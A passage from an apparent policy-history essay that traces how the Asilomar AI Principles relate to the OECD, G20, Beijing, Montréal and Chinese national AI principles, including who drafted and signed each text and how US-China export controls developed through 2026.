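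For ordinary commercial products, the preamble redirects competition in a way compatible with item 5, but it does nothing about the race that worried people at Asilomar. It also fits badly with item 4, because a firm that sells trustworthiness has a commercial reason to keep its best safety methods secret. Governments can also exploit the emphasis on trustworthiness by presenting their own companies as the trustworthy ones, and American officials later cited the OECD principles against China.

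### Why governments settled on this wording

An OECD Recommendation needs broad agreement among the members. The OECD says that governments that accept one are expected to do their utmost to implement it, and that members that do not intend to do so usually abstain. Officials in every member government therefore had a reason to check each phrase against their own laws and plans.

If each of the 36 member governments had an independent 95% chance of accepting a phrase, all 36 would accept it only about 16% of the time. If adding "appropriate to the context" raised each government's chance to 99%, all 36 would accept it about 70% of the time. Real governments bargain and follow one another's lead, so their decisions are not independent, but small chances of objection still add up quickly. A blunt phrase about an AI race would have been especially likely to draw objections, because a government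 that signed it would have had to ask whether its own national AI strategy was part of the problem.

The need for consensus explains the hedged wording of the OECD principles better than it explains the subjects they leave out. The OECD deals with economic policy, and governments were already discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva, so there was little reason to expect the OECD to take up item 18, which concerns those weapons. The committee's mandate explains more of the omissions, because it called for a text that fostered research and preserved "economic incentives to innovate". *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, the OECD's companion report from 2019, likewise covered AI "in the present and near-term".

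It is harder to tell whether the experts discussed races or long-term risk and then left them out. The OECD's summary of the group's report, *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, describes a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its life, but mentions neither races nor long-term risk. The group had subgroups on the definition of an AI system and on its life cycle, according to the OECD's list of participants. The list also includes Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, whose charter warned about an AI race, so at least one participant could have raised the matter. He may have done so and lost the argument, or may have judged that a committee on the digital economy was the wrong place for it.

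### The G20 version

G20 trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019. AI was on the agenda of G20 talks for the first time, according to The Japan Times (2019). Yoichi Iida, a Japanese official, led the AI discussions, according to the moderator of a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum that November (IGF, *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence*, 2019).

The G20 ministers had little time to draft anything new so soon after the OECD vote. They attached the OECD's five principles and five recommendations to their statement almost word for word, with American spelling. The annex published by the G20 (2019) differs from the OECD text mainly in the material around the principles and recommendations.

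| Feature | OECD Recommendation | G20 AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1, principles | Adherents "promote and implement" them | The G20 "supports" them |
| Section 2, recommendations | Adherents "implement" them in national policy | The G20 "takes note of" them |
| Preamble, with the "competitive parameter" | Included | Omitted |
| Definitions | Five terms, including "AI system" and "AI actors" | None |
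| Follow-up | Committee monitors progress and reports to the Council within five years | None |

In diplomatic language, taking note of a text means acknowledging it without approving it. Some readers missed the distinction, including James Modrall, a competition lawyer, who wrote in Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the ministers had endorsed both the OECD principles and the Recommendation as a whole. His advice that companies should not ignore such texts just because they were not binding was sounder, since legislators could easily turn principles on transparency and accountability into law.

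The distinction matters for the Asilomar comparison because Section 2 contains the recommendation on international cooperation and the only clauses that preserve anything of items 2, 3 and 4. The section that the G20 supported keeps eight Asilomar items, alters six and drops nine, including all four cooperation items.

The G20 left out the OECD's preamble, and with it the phrase about competing on trustworthiness, but kept the clause on "innovation and competition" in Section 2. Leaving out the definitions may have had a larger effect. Under the OECD's definition, a police force that runs a facial-recognition system is an AI actor and should respect privacy and freedom. The G20 text doesn't define "AI actor", so each government can decide whether the term covers its own agencies.

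### The terms on which China accepted it

China accepted the text on the same terms as every other member. In their statement (G20, 2019), the ministers call the principles "non-binding" and describe the annex as guidance for policy-makers to consider. The opening section mentions national "needs, priorities and circumstances". The ministers also promise to protect personal data "consistent with applicable frameworks", which for China means Chinese law.

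The ministers wrote the AI paragraphs on behalf of the whole G20, and the statement contains no Chinese reservation on AI. The absence is significant because the ministers did mark disagreements elsewhere. In the trade section, they wrote that "many members" wanted stronger rules on industrial subsidies, which implies that some did not.

China therefore endorsed the statement that AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". Its national Governance Principles, published eight days later, used the weaker phrase "rights and interests" and did not mention democracy. Chinese negotiators probably found the G20 wording harmless, since a change in Chinese policy would be expected to appear in the domestic document too. The Communist Party's own list of "core socialist values" includes democracy, freedom and the rule of law, and a government can interpret such words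 as it prefers when a text does not define them.

The G20 also suited China better than the OECD. China was a full member of the G20, and the ministers' statement traces the group's work on the digital economy to the 2016 Hangzhou summit, which China hosted. Accepting the OECD Recommendation itself would have meant adopting a standard that other governments had written, with no Chinese member in the expert group, and an OECD committee would monitor its implementation.

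In 2020, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, the G20's digital economy ministers supported both sections, including the recommendation on international cooperation, which had lacked this backing in 2019. Each country committed itself to advancing the principles "in accordance with national priorities", a condition that let each government decide how much to do. Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies* reproduces the ministers' text.

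### The revision of 2024

By the early 2020s the OECD had begun to discuss subjects missing from its 2019 text. In October 2022 it gathered experts to discuss future risks from AI. According to the OECD's summary (2023), they agreed that systems combining large models with reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, were a likely milestone on the way to artificial general intelligence. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) describes a standing group on the longer term.

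The Council revised the Recommendation in two steps, beginning in November 2023 with the definition of an AI system. The 2019 definition covered machines that pursue "human-defined objectives", which implied that somebody had chosen the goals. The new one covers "explicit or implicit objectives" and allows for systems that adapt after deployment. The new wording on objectives fits the worry behind item 10, Value Alignment, much better, because a system can acquire goals in training that nobody wrote down.

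The second revision, of 3 May 2024, altered the principles themselves. Under a new clause in 1.4, mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", so that people can safely override, repair or decommission systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". In the report proposing the change, the OECD (2024) explained that governments had been discussing the risk of humans losing control of AI, notably at the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Loss of control had been a central worry at Asilomar, and it entered the OECD text through a government summit.

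The clause brings the text closer to items 10, 16 and 22, but changes none of their grades. Item 10 calls for systems whose goals and behaviour match human values from the design stage onward, whereas an override is used after something has gone wrong. Item 16 covers ordinary decisions as well as emergencies. Item 22, Recursive Self-Improvement, keeps the stricter grade of "dropped", because a laboratory could build a system that copied itself and comply by fitting an off switch, which would be of little use once copies were running on other people's computers. "Altered" would also be defensible, because the clause shares the item's purpose.

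Item 5 gained more. Clause 1.5 now covers how AI actors should deal with risks, including those to safety, and recommends doing so "as appropriate, via co-operation between different AI actors". Rival laboratories are all AI actors, so the OECD text encourages developers to cooperate on safety for the first time, and the grade rises from "dropped" to "altered". The change is smaller than it looks, because the OECD explained it as cooperation up and down the supply chain, with hardware providers, investors, research institutions and the like. A company could comply by talking to its chip supplier without talking to its competitors.

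In one respect, the revision moved the principles further from Asilomar, whose items 7 and 8 they already matched imperfectly. Under the 2019 text, people harmed by an AI decision were supposed to be able to challenge it using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. According to the OECD, the version now in force lists this information in more detail but requires it only "where feasible and useful".

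The 2024 revision changed one word in the recommendation on international cooperation, from "metrics" to "indicators", and kept the "competitive parameter" in the preamble. Consensus in 2019 had produced a text that did not mention losing control. The same kind of consensus produced the override clause in 2024, after governments had started to discuss that danger among themselves. They had not yet started similar discussions about races between developers.

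None of the additions automatically applies to China. The G20 annex copies the 2019 wording, and at the end of 2023 China was still not among the 46 governments that had accepted the OECD Recommendation itself.

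## Who drafted and signed the texts, and whether they knew Asilomar

Four kinds of evidence about the drafters can help explain why a later text resembles the Asilomar list, which the grades cannot do. A citation shows that a drafter had access to the list. Personal connections, such as a drafter having signed the list or attended an FLI conference, make it likely that the drafter knew it. Dates can only rule out borrowing, and they don't here, because every later text appeared at least nine months after Asilomar. Only distinctive wording can connect a particular clause with a particular source.

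Drafters in Montréal and Beijing knew the Asilomar list but took very different things from it.

### The study behind the Beijing text

Yi Zeng, the lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, according to Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. American reports on Chinese military AI sometimes quote a different Zeng Yi, a defence-company executive.

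*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared 27 sets of AI principles five months before the Beijing text came out. Thirteen came from academic and non-profit bodies, four from governments and other public bodies, and ten from companies. The Asilomar list comes first in an order that is neither alphabetical nor chronological, so its position may reflect its prominence or nothing at all. The citation shows that the lead drafter of the Beijing text had read the Asilomar principles by December 2018.

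The three researchers picked keywords by hand for ten topics, such as collaboration, privacy and safety. To catch synonyms, they used word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words found in similar contexts get similar numbers. They had a computer rank other words by closeness to each keyword, then added to the topic every word ranked above the first one that clearly meant something else. A set of principles counted as covering a topic if it contained any of the topic's words even once. Each set's score was the share of the ten topics it covered, and one of the 27 sets covered all ten.

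This method gives a passing mention of superintelligence the same weight as a whole section on it. It also doesn't distinguish demands from suggestions, although many Asilomar items differ from their Beijing counterparts in this respect. The researchers' comments on particular words are better evidence of how they read the Asilomar list.

Zeng and colleagues used "race" as an example of an ambiguous word. In a trade-union federation's principles it referred to discrimination, so they assigned it to fairness. In the Asilomar list, they wrote, it meant "the competition across researchers and nations", so they assigned it to collaboration. They noticed the same problem with "self-improvement", which the Asilomar list treats as a danger in machines and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence recommends to researchers. They also credited Asilomar with separating two meanings of transparency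 that most other lists combined. They had therefore read at least Asilomar items 5, 7, 8, 18 and 22 closely.

The comment on races helps to explain the Beijing clause about avoiding a "malicious AI race". Zeng had already read Asilomar's race items as covering countries as well as companies, which supports reading the clause the same way. He and his colleagues connected the word "race" only with collaboration, which may be why the clause leaves out item 5's connection with safety.

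### From the study to the Beijing clauses

The study found that most of the 27 sets of principles ignored AGI and artificial superintelligence. It suggested that drafters plan for both, that companies and academics take safety more seriously, and that principles consider people and future AI together as "cognitive living systems". Several phrases from the study reappeared in the Beijing text.

| Subject | Study, December 2018 | Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | Nearest Asilomar wording |
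|---|---|---|---|
| Very advanced AI | "Long-term planning on AGI and ASI"; "strategic design" | Heading "Long-term Planning"; "Strategic designs" | Items 20 and 21: "planned for", "planning and mitigation" |
| Races | "race avoiding", under collaboration | Cooperation to "avoid malicious AI race" | Item 5: "Race Avoidance" |
| Relations between people and AI | "Harmonious Principle Design" | "Harmony and Cooperation"; "Optimizing Symbiosis" | None |
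| Safety | Keywords "controllability" and "control the risks" | Heading "Control Risks"; "controllability" | Item 6: "safe and secure" |

On very advanced AI, the Beijing wording is much closer to the study than to Asilomar, as expected given that Zeng led both. Asilomar could still have prompted his interest in the subject, but he had other sources. The 27 sets of principles in his study included OpenAI's charter, which is largely about AGI, and his own earlier Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, which covered eight of the ten topics. He also did research on AGI modelled on the brain. A set of principles from the Chinese internet company Tencent called for any future AGI or superintelligence to serve humanity, but the study did not include it.

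The race clause is easier to trace. When Zeng and his colleagues wrote about "race avoiding" in December, they cited FLI's Asilomar principles as the source, so Zeng probably still had Asilomar in mind when he wrote about avoiding a race in May. OpenAI's charter also warns of a race, and he could have taken the idea from there alone, but Asilomar is more likely to be the main source.

The study also helps explain why the Beijing text has so many altered items. It argued against adopting any existing list directly and recommended combining the lists into one framework, so even an admirer of Asilomar who followed this advice would have reworded the Asilomar items and mixed them with others.

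### Chinese guests at the 2019 conference

Participants at Asilomar in January 2017 realised that they had few contacts among Chinese AI researchers. Two years later the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its next conference, on AGI, in Puerto Rico (programme in Gronlund 2019, *Beneficial AGI 2019*). FLI's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) lists at least eight people who worked in mainland China. They included Zeng, Tiejun Huang of Peking University, three members of Tencent's research institute, a Tsinghua University computer scientist, the head of the Berggruen Institute's centre in Beijing, and the founder of an AI education company who had translated articles on AGI safety into Chinese.

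Several of them had prominent places on the programme. On 5 January, Huang sat on a panel about whether people should build superintelligence. The next morning, Zeng debated possible paths to AGI with Yoshua Bengio, Nick Bostrom and Irina Higgins of DeepMind. That afternoon, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and had been at Asilomar, gave a talk called "AGI – Racing and cooperating". Zeng may not have heard the talk, but it addressed the subject of the Beijing race clause less than five months before the clause was released.

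Brian Tse, a policy researcher affiliated with Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, spoke on 5 January about bringing China into cooperation on AGI. He proposed joint research on technical safety, Chinese membership of international industry alliances, closer ties between researchers, and links between Chinese and foreign ethical principles. He drew on Chinese sets of principles and Zeng's database of principles for the last proposal. He ended by asking the audience to support an emerging "Beijing Consensus in AI safety". The phrase suggests that he saw Chinese researchers moving towards a common position, though he may not have known that a text was coming.

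His slides are also evidence that some Chinese thinkers worried about advanced AI independently of Asilomar. He quoted Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine-learning researcher, who advised serious scientists not to touch "strong AI", because its arrival would probably bring humanity's greatest survival crisis. He also quoted the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, who warned that AI might bring an irreversible end to humanity, or at least to its history. These quotations weaken Younas's suggestion that Chinese thinkers would be less inclined than Western ones to expect a catastrophe. They also reduce the need to explain the Beijing clause on superintelligence by Asilomar's influence.

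Huang had come across FLI before the conference. Tse quoted his response to an FLI open letter signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. In it, Huang gave an optimistic estimate that AGI would arrive within 15 to 30 years. He was also secretary general of the industry alliance that endorsed the Beijing text in May. The conference therefore brought together Zeng, the lead drafter, and an officer of one of the endorsing bodies, although Zeng's study shows that he knew the Asilomar list before he attended.

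A few people could have had this much influence because the field in China was small. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, traces Chinese interest in AI safety to the concerns of a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Zeng kept up his connection with FLI. In 2023 he signed its open letter asking laboratories to pause training the largest AI models, according to MIRI.

### The same people on the national committee

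DigiChina lists seven members of the committee that issued the national Governance Principles on 17 June 2019, including Zeng and Huang. The Leverhulme Centre describes Zeng as one of the main drafters. The science ministry, which set up the committee in March, had also funded his 2018 study through a project on the social ethics of AI.

At least two of the seven members therefore knew about the worries at Asilomar, and one had just led the drafting of a clause on AI races. The committee still published a text without the words "race" or "superintelligence", and this cannot be because none of its members had heard of these ideas.

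The committee's membership suggests some possible reasons. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, chaired the committee, which also included two more academics and executives from the online retailer JD.com and the facial-recognition company Megvii. Tse's slides quote the JD.com executive, Zhou Bowen, saying that AGI had no timetable and that seven major technical problems stood in its way. Members with such views might have thought superintelligence too remote for a national text. Zeng may have agreed to save the subject for the academy's version, or the ministry may have objected. The published documents do not show which explanation is correct.

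The committee illustrates that having people in common is fairly good evidence that drafters knew an idea, but poor evidence that they adopted it. If the national principles were the only Chinese text, Zeng's link to FLI would look like a sign of influence, even though the cooperation item closest to his interests had disappeared.

### Montréal's survey of seven documents

The Montréal team also cited Asilomar. *Portrait 2018 des recommandations internationales en éthique de l'IA* (Gibert, Mondin and Chicoisne, 2018), written for the declaration's report, surveyed seven recent documents: the Asilomar principles, Google's principles, and reports from AI Now (a New York research institute), the engineers' association IEEE, Britain's Royal Society, the French data-protection authority and a French government inquiry led by the politician Cédric Villani. It left out reports that were mainly economic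 or covered a single field, such as self-driving cars.

They found 230 ethical recommendations in these documents and labelled each with one or more of the seven values in Montréal's 2017 draft. They then labelled the recommendations again with concepts drawn from what citizens had said in the workshops. The most common concept, social change brought by digital technology, applied to 96 recommendations, while consent applied to only three. They acknowledged that labelling involves interpretation and that other analysts might reach different results.

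Neither set of labels covered races between developers or arms races, the subjects of Asilomar items 5 and 18. Privacy and responsibility were on the list of values, so an Asilomar item on privacy could support a principle the team already had, but items 5 and 18 had no matching principle. The survey was therefore better at confirming Montréal's draft than at finding gaps in it, such as its omission of races.

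Gibert and colleagues did read some of the cooperation items. They observed that none of the seven documents reserved the benefits of AI for an oligarchy, a state or an organisation, and that Asilomar specified the opposite. They were clearly referring to item 23, but they treated it as a point about sharing benefits and did not mention superintelligence, the only technology it covers. They also described the seven documents as prosaic and far from the existential concerns of writers such as Bostrom. That is true of most of them, but grouping Asilomar with six near-term reports hid what was distinctive about it. Item 21 of the Asilomar list, for example, mentions "catastrophic or existential risks".

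They were struck by how much the documents agreed, and offered several explanations. The drafters might have avoided divisive subjects, or might really agree about AI. The documents might also agree because they came from rich Western countries with similar liberal and democratic values. On this last point, they noted that the documents did not address how to regulate AI internationally, without which any one country could do little. The criticism also applies to Asilomar, since items 18 and 23 concern relations between states but propose no regulation.

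The survey suggests one reason why they did not borrow item 5. Gibert and colleagues thought Asilomar and AI Now approached the subject from the point of view of companies, which could develop safety tools, self-regulation rules and good-practice guides. The French and British reports relied more on legislation and public institutions. A team that hoped for new laws would have seen a promise between rival laboratories as more self-regulation.

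Montréal also had personal links with Asilomar. Bengio, one of the declaration's first drafters, is listed as a signatory in the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). Montréal, like Beijing, is therefore linked to Asilomar by both a citation and people. But no Montréal clause contains a phrase as specific as "race avoiding", and the declaration's distinctive parts, on animals, solidarity and citizens' deliberation, do not come from Asilomar. Gibert and colleagues noted that none of the seven documents mentioned the well-being of animals.

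### Traces of Asilomar at the OECD

Besides Jack Clark of OpenAI, at least two members of the OECD's expert group had some contact with the people around Asilomar. Cyrus Hodes and Nicolas Miailhe, who had founded an AI initiative at the non-profit The Future Society, sat on panels at FLI's 2019 conference, and their conference biographies mention the OECD group. Hodes's panel was about opportunities for governments to cooperate and whether they could identify shared goals. Miailhe's was about laws and institutions, and included a researcher from Tencent.

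That conference ended on 7 January 2019, before the OECD group's last two meetings. The final one coincided with the World Government Summit in Dubai, where Hodes and Miailhe ran a round table on the governance of AI. They were very well placed to bring in a clause on AI races if the group had wanted one.

The documents contain much weaker evidence of a connection to Asilomar. An archived Wikipedia article, *Future of Life Institute*, cites a PDF called "Asilomar Principles" and gives the OECD as its publisher. If the reference is accurate, the OECD had a copy of the list, but the reference does not show who used it or when. The OECD did not mention Asilomar when it announced its principles. It compared them with its own guidelines on privacy and corporate governance, and the only other AI guidelines it mentioned were written by a European Commission expert group.

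The Commission's group is another possible indirect route. Its members included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI and a sponsor of the Asilomar conference, and Francesca Rossi of IBM, a scientific adviser to FLI. But the more steps an idea passes through, the harder it is to trace from the final text. The OECD's clauses on privacy, safety and accountability could have come from almost any of these sources, and the phrase that would have pointed to Asilomar is missing.

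The case for Asilomar's influence on the OECD principles therefore rests on three of the group's more than 50 members. The principles contain no known citation of Asilomar and none of its distinctive wording, and government delegates decided the final text. It is reasonable to say that some of the experts knew Asilomar, but not that the OECD principles are derived from it.

### Counting the signatories

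The Asilomar list grew from about 800 signatures to over 1,500, according to CSER, the Cambridge centre that Ó hÉigeartaigh directed, and to more than 3,800 by August 2018. A copy of Wikipedia's article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* lists 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, a total of 5,720. The California resolution of 2023 gives the same total, so signing had practically stopped by then, although the Future of Life Institute still invites people to sign. Its 2023 letter asking for a pause in training large models drew 31,810 signatures, more than five times as many.

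FLI divides its signatories into researchers and others and publishes no count by country, so its totals don't show how many lived in China. It offers the list in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian and German, which made signing easier for people outside the English-speaking world. The 11 signatories it highlighted by name in 2018, including Hassabis, Musk and Hawking, all worked in the United States, Britain or Canada. It also mentioned research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI, but no one at a Chinese company. Organisations usually advertise their most impressive supporters, so FLI would probably have mentioned a senior Chinese signatory, but it could easily have left out less famous ones.

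Of the 5,720 signatories, 69% were not AI or robotics researchers. Only people who develop AI can follow item 5, on avoiding a race, so an actor who signed it was offering moral support. The 69% may include some executives with real power over laboratories, but the total greatly overstates the number of people who could have avoided a race by keeping their word.

On 30 August 2018 the California Legislature endorsed all 23 Asilomar principles without a dissenting vote. Kevin Kiley, the assemblyman who led the resolution, said that it would help to "reinforce California's competitive edge" in AI and spread the benefits widely. Jessica Cussins, who led FLI's work on AI policy, hoped for norms to "counteract dangerous race dynamics". The two aims are compatible if competitors maintain their safety standards, as principle 5 allows, but a legislator could evidently support the principles to gain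 a competitive advantage.

The Montréal Declaration's 2,200 or so signatories come to fewer than half of Asilomar's total.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence lists Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the industry alliance as endorsers of the Beijing AI Principles, and ends the list with "etc." All the named endorsers are Chinese. The "etc." could include a foreign body, but the academy wanted to reach readers abroad and would have had good reason to name it. According to Xinhua, Zeng said at the launch that the principles showed a willingness to "create a dialogue with the international society", but they appear to have had no foreign endorsers at that point.

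Reports also differ on who endorsed the principles in China. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) says that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent did so themselves, while Xinhua mentions an industry alliance "involving firms like" these three. The academy's account supports Xinhua, since it lists only the alliance. This matters for anyone who wants to hold a company to the race clause, because an alliance can endorse a text without each member agreeing to every sentence, and Baidu could plausibly say that it never signed.

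Governments mattered more at the OECD and the G20. The OECD Recommendation gained only four adherents between 2019 and the end of 2023, for a total of 46. The G20 ministers' statement of June 2019 extended the principles to six more countries at once: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The G20 then consisted of 19 countries and the European Union, and the other 13 countries had already accepted the OECD text.

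The texts that covered cooperation most fully thus had the weakest signatories. Individuals and one state legislature backed the Asilomar principles, and Chinese research bodies and an alliance backed the Beijing principles. The G20 text was the only later one that the US and Chinese governments both accepted in 2019, and the section they supported has no item on cooperation.

### What a signature required, and who checks

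| Text | What the signatory or issuer undertook | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | Public support for the list | Nobody |
| California resolution, 2018 | The Legislature's support, without new duties | Nobody |
| Montréal Declaration | Public support for ten principles | Nobody named in the text |
| Beijing AI Principles | Endorsement of 15 principles and of efforts to put them into practice | Nobody named in the text |
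| National Governance Principles | No signatures; guidance from a committee to everyone involved in AI | Nobody named in the text |
| OECD AI Principles | Governments promote and implement the principles and recommendations | An OECD committee, which reports to the Council |
| G20 AI Principles, 2019 | Governments support the principles and take note of the recommendations | Nobody |

The signing page for the Asilomar list includes a request for support and an address for correcting mistaken signatures, but no request that signatories report what they have done since, so outsiders would have trouble finding out whether a laboratory director who signed in 2017 had ever discussed safety with a competitor.

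The Beijing text promises more follow-up but doesn't say who should do it. One of its principles calls for detailed guidelines in particular fields and for promoting the principles throughout research, development and use. The drafters left the endorsers to decide what that meant. Zeng was also the founding director of the academy's centre for AI ethics. The centre could have monitored the endorsers, but it belonged to the organisation that had released the text, and it had no stated power over Baidu or Tsinghua.

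The national principles differ in that nobody outside the committee signed them. They call on developers, users and other parties to obey laws and ethical standards strictly, and call for a system of accountability that would make each party's duties clear. Chinese authorities can punish a company that breaks a law on personal data, whether or not it has heard of the principles. But no Chinese law required "open collaboration" across borders, so the passage closest to Asilomar's cooperation items had the least legal backing.

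Only the OECD set up a regular check on whether governments followed the principles. Governments that accept a Recommendation are supposed to do their utmost to carry it out, and the Committee on Digital Economy Policy had to monitor progress and report to the Council within five years, by May 2024. Such reports can embarrass a government that has done nothing and show others what has worked. But the committee's delegates come from the governments it reviews, it cannot impose penalties, and it examines only what governments do. If a company in California cut its safety tests to overtake a rival in Beijing, the committee might ask whether American policy encouraged trustworthy AI, but it would not investigate the company. It has even less to ask about China, which accepted the wording only through the G20, without the monitoring.

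## Whether the principles restrained American and Chinese policy

Nobody checks whether the United States and China follow the G20 AI Principles, so any evidence of restraint would have to come from how the two governments treated each other afterwards. Since 2019 the United States has blacklisted many Chinese AI companies and limited China's access to advanced chips, while China has pushed its companies towards domestic technology. American officials sometimes held back, but apparently to protect trade, supply chains or diplomacy rather than to follow the principles.

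### What restraint would look like

Officials who took the principles seriously might postpone or narrow a measure, cite the principles to justify a decision, or talk less about winning. Citing the principles would be the most informative sign, because governments often postpone or narrow measures to protect their own companies or gain something in a negotiation.

None of the texts, read strictly, rules out export controls. A fairer test of the principles is whether the worry behind them, that a race between countries would be dangerous, made either government more cautious.

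The principles' effect on American and Chinese policy is hard to test, because the conflict between the two countries began before any of the 2019 texts appeared. China announced in July 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 the United States put tariffs on Chinese goods, temporarily cut off the phone maker ZTE from American suppliers, and passed the Export Control Reform Act, on which most of the later measures rest. There is also no comparison case showing what the two countries would have done without the principles. The United States blacklisted 28 organisations in October 2019. If officials had wanted to list 31 and the principles had persuaded them to spare three, nobody outside the government would have noticed.

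A policy document's failure to mention the principles is only moderate evidence that they didn't influence the policy. An agency issuing an export rule has to show that a statute authorizes the rule, but it has no legal reason to mention a G20 declaration.

### Export controls and company listings

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of sensitive American technology. Anyone supplying items covered by American export rules to a foreign organisation on its Entity List needs a licence from the bureau. The table lists the bureau's main measures against China since 2019.

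| Date | Measure | Reason the bureau gave | References to the 2019 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2019 | Lists Huawei and 68 foreign affiliates | Alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran | None |
| 9 October 2019 | Lists 20 police bodies and eight companies | Repression and surveillance in Xinjiang | None |
| 7 October 2022 | Restricts advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking tools | Military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance | None in its statement of reasons |
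| 17 October 2023 | Tightens the 2022 controls | Chips "critical for military advantage" | None in its summary of the purpose |
| 2 December 2024 | Lists 140 more entities and restricts high-bandwidth memory | To impair the production of advanced chips | None in the abstract |
| 15 January 2026 | Relaxes the review of Nvidia H200 sales | American superiority and leadership in AI | None |
| 16 November 2026 | Restricts remote use of advanced chips | To stop companies getting round existing controls | None in its statement of purpose |

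The Huawei listing appeared in the US government's official journal on 21 May 2019, the day before the OECD Council adopted its Recommendation. The timing was probably a coincidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites a 13-count indictment accusing Huawei of breaking American sanctions on Iran and deceiving the officials who enforced them, and does not mention AI among the reasons for the listing. American officials could promote cooperation on AI at the OECD and restrict exports to one of China's largest technology companies in the same week without contradicting themselves, because the OECD text does not cover export controls.

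The October listing had much more to do with the principles. In *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the Bureau of Industry and Security accused police bodies in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China, of mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities, and accused eight companies of enabling them, including the AI firms SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek. Exactly four months earlier, G20 ministers, including China's, had supported the statement that AI actors should respect human rights and privacy. The bureau justified the listing by the "foreign policy interests of the United States", although it could have cited China's own commitment. In remarks reported in Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross presented individual liberty as the American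 environment in which the technology had developed, not as a standard that China had accepted.

Megvii's case shows how little protection the principles gave. The US added the company to its Entity List even though one of its executives sat on the committee that had issued China's national Governance Principles, which include a clause on privacy, in June. According to Baker McKenzie's *US Government Adds 28 Chinese Entities Associated with Human Rights Violations*, this appeared to be the first time the Bureau of Industry and Security had used the list against companies over human rights abuses that did not otherwise involve items under its control. If the values in the 2019 texts had any effect here, they made American policy harsher.

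The bureau made the October listing slightly milder than Huawei's, though for reasons unconnected with AI. It would judge on their merits applications to export a few goods, such as those that protect against chemical and biological agents, and would normally refuse the rest.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved from naming companies to controlling a whole class of technology. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required exporters to get a licence to send chips above a certain performance to China, which the bureau would normally refuse. The rule also covered many chips made abroad, if their makers relied on certain American technology or software. It restricted chipmaking equipment, and American citizens needed a licence to help Chinese factories make the most advanced chips. The bureau expected 1,600 extra licence applications a year. It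 also tightened the rules for 28 organisations already on the Entity List. These were not the same 28 as in October 2019, although SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, iFlytek and Dahua were in both groups.

In its reasons for the 2022 rule, the bureau cited an American intelligence assessment of China's nuclear forces and China's announcement that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. Neither text had legal force, so the bureau evidently did not omit the 2019 principles merely because they were nonbinding. It treated China's stated ambition to lead as evidence of its intentions and ignored its stated commitment to responsible AI.

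The bureau narrowed the 2022 rule too. It allowed case-by-case review of applications for chipmaking equipment bound for factories in China if the factories' owners were headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries, and it issued a temporary licence to limit the damage to supply chains. Both concessions protected American and allied businesses. The bureau also said it would replace its controls on advanced computing chips with multilateral ones if an international export-control group adopted them, so it had in mind cooperation among countries that restricted exports.

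President Biden's officials tightened the export controls several more times. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the October 2023 rules reinforced those of 2022. The December 2024 measures added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor (Friedman and O'Casey 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). China responded the next day, citing national security, by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers use.

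### The plans of July 2025

The American and Chinese governments published AI plans within three days of each other in July 2025. The White House plan, *Winning the Race*, opens by describing a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It recommends stricter enforcement of the chip controls, including ways to verify where advanced chips are, and pressure on allies to adopt matching restrictions.

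The plan lists the OECD and the G20 among the international bodies that had proposed frameworks for governing AI, and complains that too many such efforts favoured burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or showed the influence of Chinese companies. It doesn't single out the OECD principles, which the same president's first administration had helped to negotiate in 2019. Still, a government that felt bound by the principles would hardly have criticised the organisations behind them in this way.

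China's Global AI Governance Action Plan came out on 26 July and was conciliatory, unlike the combative American plan. It called for global cooperation and gave the central role to the United Nations rather than the G20. However, China wrote it for foreign governments. Xi Jinping had told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that China must firmly hold the initiative in developing and governing AI, and build hardware and software that it could control independently. His domestic message had changed little since October 2018, before any of the Chinese principles, when he told the Politburo that AI was an important means of winning the initiative in global technological competition.

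American language hardened over the same period. In February 2019 Donald Trump signed an order on *maintaining* American leadership in AI, and by 2021 a commission set up by Congress had titled half of its final report "Winning the Technology Competition". The 2025 plan referred to the race in its title. Talking less about winning would have been the easiest sign of restraint for governments to give, but it appeared only in Chinese texts meant for readers abroad.

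### Chip sales up to late 2026

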